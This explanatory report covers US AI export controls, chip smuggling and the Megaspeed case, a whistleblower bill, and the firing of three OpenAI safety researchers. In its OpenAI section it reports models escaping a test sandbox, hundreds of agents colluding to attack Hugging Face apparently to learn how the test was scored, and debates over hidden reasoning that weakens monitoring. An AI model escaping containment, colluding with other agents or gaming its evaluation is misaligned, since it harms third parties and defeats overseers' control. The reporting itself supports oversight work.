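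Stamos conceded that Fable could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a vulnerability is real, which an attacker could use as a blueprint. But he thought only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He also feared the precedent, telling Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had signalled that American models "can't do defensive security research". The signatories asked for rules made through a democratic process and for time to fix problems before enforcement, according to Defense One (2026). Many of them work in security and benefit from tools like Fable, but their work also enabled them to judge what the jailbreak had revealed, though not any secret evidence about China.

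In Congress, Representative Pramila Jayapal criticised the order as ad hoc. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a framework that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the framework. Developers may well conclude from this answer that the framework is no longer voluntary.

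Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it said that losing Fable threatened its existence. The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether BIS can treat remote use of a model as an export, and Commerce could still send a similar letter to another developer.

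## Chip smuggling and the bill to pay export whistleblowers

The order on Anthropic's models was an unusual use of export law. In AI, BIS usually regulates hardware, especially the advanced chips, many of them Nvidia's, that companies need to train and run large models. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get them there. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines.

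### How BIS loses track of a chip

Nvidia designs its chips and has most of them made in Taiwan. A server builder installs them in machines, and a distributor may sell the machines to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Each of these sales can be lawful. If the operator then ships the machines on to a Chinese buyer without a licence, it has diverted them, but the earlier paperwork still lists Malaysia as the destination.

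In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) explains that neither BIS nor the exporters can fully see where chips end up or who owns them. He attributes this partly to the law, because exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew of the violation. An exporter may therefore run less risk if it asks its customers few questions.

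BIS can send an officer to check that the machines are where the buyer said they would be, but an inspection shows only where they are that day. In June 2025, BIS had one such officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and its total budget was $191 million.

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way. Grunewald cites three cases from 2024 that together involved nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million. Procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers support these cases. Estimates of the total are much rougher. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, which Nvidia had never been able to sell there legally. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) puts the number of smuggled advanced chips in the hundreds of thousands. IAPS is a think tank that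 supports the whistleblower bill, and Grunewald works there.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of smuggling chips. BIS moved to close this gap only on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Before then, a cloud company might have broken no rule by letting a Chinese customer use its servers in Malaysia, even though shipping the same servers to Shanghai without a licence would almost certainly have broken one.

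### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was a major customer of Nvidia. US authorities suspect it of diverting AI chips to China. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation of Megaspeed. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" revealed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then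 took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges and did not identify the chips or the rules involved.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a less flattering account of the transfer from the New York Times. Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and Commerce handed it to Justice in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce cannot bring criminal charges itself, so it would be expected to transfer the case if its agents had found signs of a crime. The order of events does not establish that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer.

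The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The officials had also concluded that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later after President Trump lobbied the board. China calls the spying claim groundless. MeriTalk, citing CNN, reports that officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had reached no conclusion.

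Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The spying and smuggling allegations are separate, so evidence for one would not prove the other.

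On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations that need a licence for US exports, which the department will probably refuse. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, demanding to know "why this took so long". Commerce had been investigating for about two years, but it acted 25 days after the Times article. It may have waited to avoid disturbing a criminal case. It had also added nobody else to the list since October 2025, so the delay may have had little to do with Megaspeed.

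Observers also disagree about how much the listing changed. Chris McGuire, who had criticised the order on Anthropic's models, pointed out that Commerce had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

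### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Testifying before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more guarded. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so later, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting any. Both statements describe what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted thousands of chips.

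Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025, five months before the Bloomberg interview. Huang said he found out about the listing only "sometime later" and could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. He answered that his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips.

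Teter had testified to two House committees behind closed doors the day before. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Without a public transcript, it is hard to judge how serious the contradiction was.

### Who found the violations

No employee of Nvidia or Megaspeed has come forward publicly as a whistleblower. The US government says its own "proactive monitoring" started the investigation, and Nvidia made its no-sell decision the month after investigators asked for its records. An insider may still have helped, since that monitoring could include following up a confidential tip. Much of what the public learned later came from journalists, and the claim about Alice Huang came from intelligence officials' conclusions rather than from inside either company.

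Outside analysts found the largest known violation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) that reached the Chinese company Huawei through front companies, according to IAPS. They were enough for over a million Huawei Ascend 910C processors. The research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend chip, found that TSMC appeared to have made it, and told TSMC, which reported the matter to US authorities. By then, millions of dies had been shipped.

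TechInsights could discover this only once it had a finished chip to examine. Someone at one of the front companies might have known much earlier where the dies were going, and perhaps someone at TSMC had doubts about the customer. The chance of learning this earlier is the best argument for paying informants. Singapore's arrest of three men in early 2025, over servers worth $390 million, followed an anonymous tip, which is some evidence that people will come forward even without a large reward.

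### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. It would add a reward programme to the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind BIS's controls. The programme would cover violations involving any item under that law, not only the chips mentioned in the bill's title.

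Under the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a whistleblower is any individual who gives the secretary of commerce information about a possible violation. Foreigners qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. Federal employees doing their jobs do not qualify, nor do people on certain US blacklists, including the Entity List. An ordinary employee of Megaspeed could still report, because blacklisting a company doesn't put its staff on the list.

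An award requires "original information", which has to meet four conditions:

- It comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.
- The secretary does not already know it from another source.
- It does not come exclusively from the news, a hearing or a government report, unless the whistleblower was the source.
- The whistleblower offers it voluntarily, before any official asks for it.

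The word "analysis" could cover people like the TechInsights researchers, who had no inside access. The second condition is harder to meet. A Megaspeed technician who came forward in 2026 could probably not claim an award for telling Commerce that the company was under suspicion, though records showing where particular servers had gone might be new.

People could report through a secure website or anonymously, including through a lawyer. To receive an award, a whistleblower would need to have submitted the information under penalty of perjury, and the secretary could require a name before paying. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's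 office, gives 30 days, which does not match the text the Senate passed.

The award is 10–30% of the fine the government collects. An earlier version of the bill, as IAPS describes it, applied only to penalties above $1 million. The Senate's text has no minimum, so a whistleblower could earn an award even if the fine is small.

Suppose a distributor smuggles servers worth $50 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, here $100 million. If BIS collected the whole amount, the whistleblower would get between $10 million and $30 million, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Two colleagues who reported together would split the award equally. If the distributor could pay only $5 million, the award would be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and if it had no money, there would be no award.

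The bill does not guarantee payment even after a successful case, because it provides only that the secretary "may" pay. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers who meet its conditions. The bill also mentions rewards for tips that lead to forfeiture of property, but it bases the amount of an award only on fines. A tip might therefore earn nothing if agents seize a shipment but no one is fined.

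The bill normally bars awards to some people who learn of violations through compliance or audit work, and to people who obtained their information through a crime. It makes exceptions, for example when 120 days have passed since the whistleblower told a supervisor or the company's chief legal or compliance officer. As drafted, the exceptions apply to both groups, so someone who stole documents might still qualify four months after telling a supervisor. IAPS suggested closing this gap, but it remains in the Senate's text.

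### Protection against retaliation

The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for a lawful report. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. Workers would generally have six years to sue, compared with the 180 days that Sarbanes-Oxley allows for a complaint to OSHA. People who report information they know to be false would lose the protection.

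The bill covers reports to an employer as well as to the government, but it may not protect someone who has told only their employer. It protects "whistleblowers", whom it defines as people who have given information to the secretary of commerce. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim in *Digital Realty* because of a similar definition. If courts read this bill the same way, an engineer who reports smuggling to her manager would also need to tell Commerce before the company retaliates. In California, section 1102.5 would probably protect her internal report anyway, because unlicensed exports are illegal.

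### The SEC's record

The sponsors modelled the programme on the SEC's, which Dodd-Frank created in 2010. Grunewald describes a case in which three insiders helped reveal that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and the SEC later awarded the three a combined $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

By mid-2025 the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Since awards are 10–30% of penalties, Grunewald infers that whistleblowers had helped with cases that brought $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. These figures show that people respond to the rewards and that the SEC can use their information, but not how many of the cases the SEC would have won anyway. Research that Grunewald cites suggests that the programme reduced fraud in financial reporting, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen compliance, though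 he concedes that its effect on violations has been little studied.

The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, which is encouraging for an export programme that would depend on informants in Singapore or Malaysia. But the SEC deals largely with companies that have money and a presence in American markets, while chip smugglers often work through small resellers that have neither. Its record is therefore a better guide to how the programme would work against American server builders and large distributors than against shell companies abroad.

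People who report export violations already have some ways to earn a reward, but none is designed specifically for those violations. The Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, pays for tips on money laundering and sanctions violations, but a tip that leads only to a civil penalty from BIS does not qualify, according to IAPS. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* also lists a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

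### Objections to paying informants

Awards of several million dollars could tempt people to exaggerate or invent violations. The bill tries to deter this with the perjury requirement and a power to ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. But the perjury requirement applies only to people who want an award. A competitor who wanted to cause trouble could send an anonymous tip at little risk, and BIS would still have to assess it within 60 days.

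Some critics of reward programmes worry that people will stage violations in order to report them. Grunewald replies that this would lose them money, since the award is always smaller than the fine. An employee could profit by luring an employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no case of this happening under a similar programme.

Employers may also fear that staff will skip internal channels. In the SEC's 2021 financial year, three-quarters of whistleblowers had first tried to report internally, according to IAPS. The SEC encourages internal reporting by letting whistleblowers keep their claim to an award if the company then reports itself. The Senate bill's definition of original information does not include this protection. An employee who warned the company could lose the award if the company reported to Commerce first, so a well-advised employee might go straight to Commerce.

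The objection about staffing is more serious, because more tips are of little use if nobody has time to investigate them. IAPS answers that insiders' tips would come with better evidence, and that BIS's funding rose by 23% in the 2026 financial year. It also expects the programme to pay for itself through a new fund that receives fines, and thinks the penalties BIS already collects (a median of $29 million a year since 2011) would let the programme grow quickly.

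That last argument does not fit the text the Senate passed. The fund would receive only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information. Until the first of those fines arrived, perhaps years later, BIS would have to run the programme from its existing budget. The fund also seems to exclude fines from Justice Department criminal cases, such as any arising from the Megaspeed investigation. Once all awards were paid, BIS could spend the remaining money on enforcement generally, and anything unspent at the end of the year would go to the Treasury. IAPS had advised against letting BIS spend the money so broadly, because it could give the agency a reason to seek unjust fines.

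The Megaspeed case also complicates the argument for the bill. Commerce had a lead in 2024 and could have requested Nvidia's records in 2025, but it did not blacklist the company until November 2026. An insider could have sped up the case by supplying shipping records or photographs, but Commerce delayed even though it already had reason to suspect the company.

All reports that qualify for an award would go to the secretary of commerce, who would also decide whether to pay. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on Megaspeed. Whatever they find, a whistleblower might hesitate to rely on an official whose conduct was in question. The 60-day deadline would help a little, but officials could still judge a report not credible.

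Grunewald mentions that Congress could reduce this dependence by letting private citizens sue export violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does. About 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that act in 2022 came from such suits. But a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and that decision was on appeal when Grunewald wrote.

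Informants abroad would face greater risks than Americans and might earn less. BIS may be unable to collect a fine from a Malaysian reseller with no American assets, in which case the informant would get no award. Informants abroad may also lack protection against dismissal. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York held that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation rules did not cover a compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China. Commerce would have to keep informants' identities confidential, but it could share information about them with foreign police on whatever assurances the secretary considered appropriate. A technician in a country friendly to China might reasonably decide not to come forward, even for $10 million.

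### Sales that may break no rule

The bill would pay only for reports of violations, so someone who reported lawful but dangerous conduct would receive nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied Singapore units of blacklisted Chinese firms, which may have been lawful. Blacklisting a company does not always cover its foreign subsidiaries, and BIS had suspended a rule that would have extended many listings to majority-owned subsidiaries. The suspension was for one year from November 2025. It is also unclear whether remote use of an AI model counts as an export.

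An employee who thought these sales helped the Chinese military could have told Commerce about them. If the information pointed to a "possible violation", the bill might have protected the employee from retaliation even if the sales turned out to be legal. But legal sales would not have led to a fine, so the employee would have received no award. If the company's lawyers had already confirmed that the sales were lawful, the protection would have been doubtful too.

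The government can also license sales that an employee considers dangerous. Records released by Representative Brian Mast showed that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by that May, and Nvidia has since said it halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could sell to China. Nobody could have earned a reward for reporting shipments made under those licences.

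### The bill's status in December 2026

The House received the Senate's bill on 21 May and held it "at the desk", according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Leaders can bring a bill held there to a vote without sending it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, as WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records. The full House does not appear to have voted on either version.

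The other possible route was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 4 December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three other chip bills to it, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
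| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and allow the United States to impose controls on foreign firms |

Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention the whistleblower bill in their accounts of the negotiations. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the bill could still have been included, but there was no public sign that it had been.

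The Chip Security Act addresses part of the same problem with technology. A tracker could alert BIS that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, without anyone risking their job. Nvidia had earlier belonged to an industry group that doubted whether tracking was feasible, but on 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its tracking software. But a tracker cannot reveal who set up a front company or which manager knew where the chips were going, and a customer in Shanghai may still be using a server that stays in Malaysia.

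The whistleblower bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes office. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

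## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026

On or shortly before 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny it and believe OpenAI punished them for pressing safety concerns or for working closely with outside researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for an outside review of the company's most serious security incident, so the dispute is partly about conversations that he says were part of his job.

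### The Hugging Face break-in and the outside review

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month. It then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine its records.

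Their report of 26 August gave the public a much better idea of the scale of the attack. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR also thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

The researchers had only six days on site, up from an initial two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The review could therefore show that the incident was large, but it could easily have missed things.

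OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the reviewers should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from them, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs.

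### The leak inquiry

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This helps people see what a model is doing and why, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the break-in. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable but would be harder to monitor.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

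OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 pm.

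OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak, since a rival could profit from knowing how its models work. It may also have been nervous about spying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive OpenAI meetings came only weeks earlier. But the suspected route was indirect. One of the three would have had to tell Greenblatt about the design, and Greenblatt, or someone he told, would have had to tell a reporter. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to any reporter, at The Information or elsewhere.

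The use of disappearing messages proves little. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and many people use them for innocent reasons. Once a message has been deleted, neither OpenAI nor Korbak can show whether it contained a secret. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

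### Three different accounts

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details of what he had said or when. He had talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

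Before either joined OpenAI, Balesni led a 2025 paper with Korbak on preserving readable chains of thought. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni sent it to a Slack channel that included Pachocki, then wrote a similar proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and he removed company secrets before sharing it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

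Greenblatt's two roles make these accounts harder to judge. OpenAI had given him access to its logs as an investigator, and he was also campaigning for a policy that OpenAI had not adopted. Permission to discuss either the investigation or the policy with him would not necessarily cover the other. OpenAI has not said which conversations it objected to.

**Wang** had campaigned for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. Financial Express quotes her as saying that her phone mixed the inbox with her own, that she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and that she immediately told the executive.

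OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the case against Wang less clear. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with what she read, but she says she shared none of it.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond their mandate, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They made three recommendations:

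1. OpenAI must keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
2. It must preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, meaning people's ability to tell from a model's visible reasoning what it is doing and why.
3. It must continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

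They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This was probably the most useful request because OpenAI could grant it without conceding anything about the dismissals. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and policies were still being developed during the work. If so, an employee could have broken a rule that nobody had yet explained, although OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear.

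OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It separately told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

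The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He also quotes an earlier post by Korbak, who was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That post partly supports the company's claim that it tolerates criticism. Managers could still have treated a suspected breach more harshly because it involved a persistent critic.

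The three researchers were at least able to argue their case in public. In early 2024, a departing employee who criticised OpenAI risked losing vested equity. No report suggests that the company threatened to take equity from the three.

### What neither side has documented

- OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke.
- The researchers do not appear to have published the permissions they describe, or Wang's requests to the IT department.
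- Nobody has published the Signal messages, and some of them may no longer exist.
- The identity of The Information's source is still unknown.
- No public record shows when OpenAI decided to fire the three, or whether their safety work came up in that discussion.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable and may also protect the people concerned. But that policy doesn't explain why the three, by their own account, never received a written explanation. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

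He has also sounded less certain about the motive over time. At first he wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). After the Journal's later article, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. That explanation also seems plausible, because a company hunting for a leak might suspect the people who talked most to outsiders, and at OpenAI those included its safety researchers.

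### Can the law protect a conversation with an evaluator?

Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job is a good answer to the charge that he did so, but it doesn't make those conversations protected disclosures. Whistleblower laws list who may receive a report, and METR is a private nonprofit that can't compel a company to act. OpenAI's own assurances had a similar limit. In 2024 the company said its whistleblower policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

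California's section 1102.5 is the most promising of the general laws, assuming the three worked in California. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would be hard to use, and Dodd-Frank would require a report to the SEC. A lawyer might argue that METR counted as a colleague with authority to investigate, but the argument looks weak because METR's researchers were not OpenAI employees. A report can be protected even if making it is part of someone's job, but it must still go to one of the recipients listed in the law.

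The three researchers' complaints to their own managers are more likely to count as protected disclosures. But the researchers also needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law, and no general law appears to require a company to keep its models' reasoning readable. A complaint about the break-in would be stronger, since entering another company's systems without permission is often illegal, but it isn't known whether any of the three made one. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, may protect some reports of danger even when no other law has been broken.

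Balesni has described one complaint that might come closer. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. thezvi quotes his account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A lawyer could present this as a report that OpenAI was misleading the public, which California's Unfair Competition Law can forbid. That argument would be weak, because OpenAI had not yet signed the contracts and the colleagues Balesni asked may have had no power over them.

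At-will employment would generally let OpenAI fire the three researchers even if it mistakenly believed they had leaked something. But if they could show that a protected report had contributed to the decision, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, and its public statements would not be nearly enough to meet it.

Several unknown facts could change the result. If some of the other employees OpenAI questioned in the same inquiry had also used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, a court might infer that the company was looking for an excuse to remove its critics. It would also matter if one of the three had contacted the state attorney general, or if OpenAI thought one was about to, because section 1102.5 covers both situations. Nothing public suggests that either happened.

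If one of the researchers did reveal a secret design, their legal position would be much worse, because OpenAI could rely on the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 and the federal immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators. Their position would be stronger if OpenAI had authorised them to share the information, so the written terms of METR's review could be important evidence.

California restricts employers' access to workers' personal messages but lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The request for the Signal chats with Greenblatt may therefore have been lawful. It is less clear that OpenAI could insist on seeing anything else on the phones during the search.

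Evaluators need company staff to speak candidly, although there are reasons not to protect every conversation between them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But a company that could not discipline staff for what they told METR might keep METR out, or let only a few trusted people speak to it. Some of what safety researchers know would also be valuable to competitors.

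Anthropic addressed part of the problem by specifying what staff may say. In October it agreed to give METR's researchers employee-like access, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An employee could usually describe a safety failure to METR under that rule, but could not explain a secret architecture. But a company policy is weaker than a statute because the company can change it.

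### Reactions in Congress and among staff

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded to the first report with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers". According to Common Dreams, he promised to send OpenAI a letter demanding transparency, but neither the letter nor a reply appears to have become public. The word "whistleblowers" fits the warnings that the researchers gave inside OpenAI, but it fits the alleged leak less well because they deny leaking anything.

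Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not dare to tell auditors what was really going on. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI earlier, said the dismissals would discourage dissent. Girish Sastry, who had also left earlier, accused the company of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. His accusation recalls OpenAI's dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024.

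thezvi noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented at all. Fear would explain that silence, but so would the ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal. The public evidence of a chilling effect comes almost entirely from the three researchers and people who sympathise with them. Still, it would be surprising if the dismissals had no effect on how freely OpenAI's staff spoke to evaluators.

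### The evaluator contracts

OpenAI did sign the contracts it had promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, which it also linked to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access" to internal models and systems. The terms differ considerably:

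| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second, broader assessment still needs an agreed scope |
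| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

This falls well short of what an employee can see. According to Von Arx, none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

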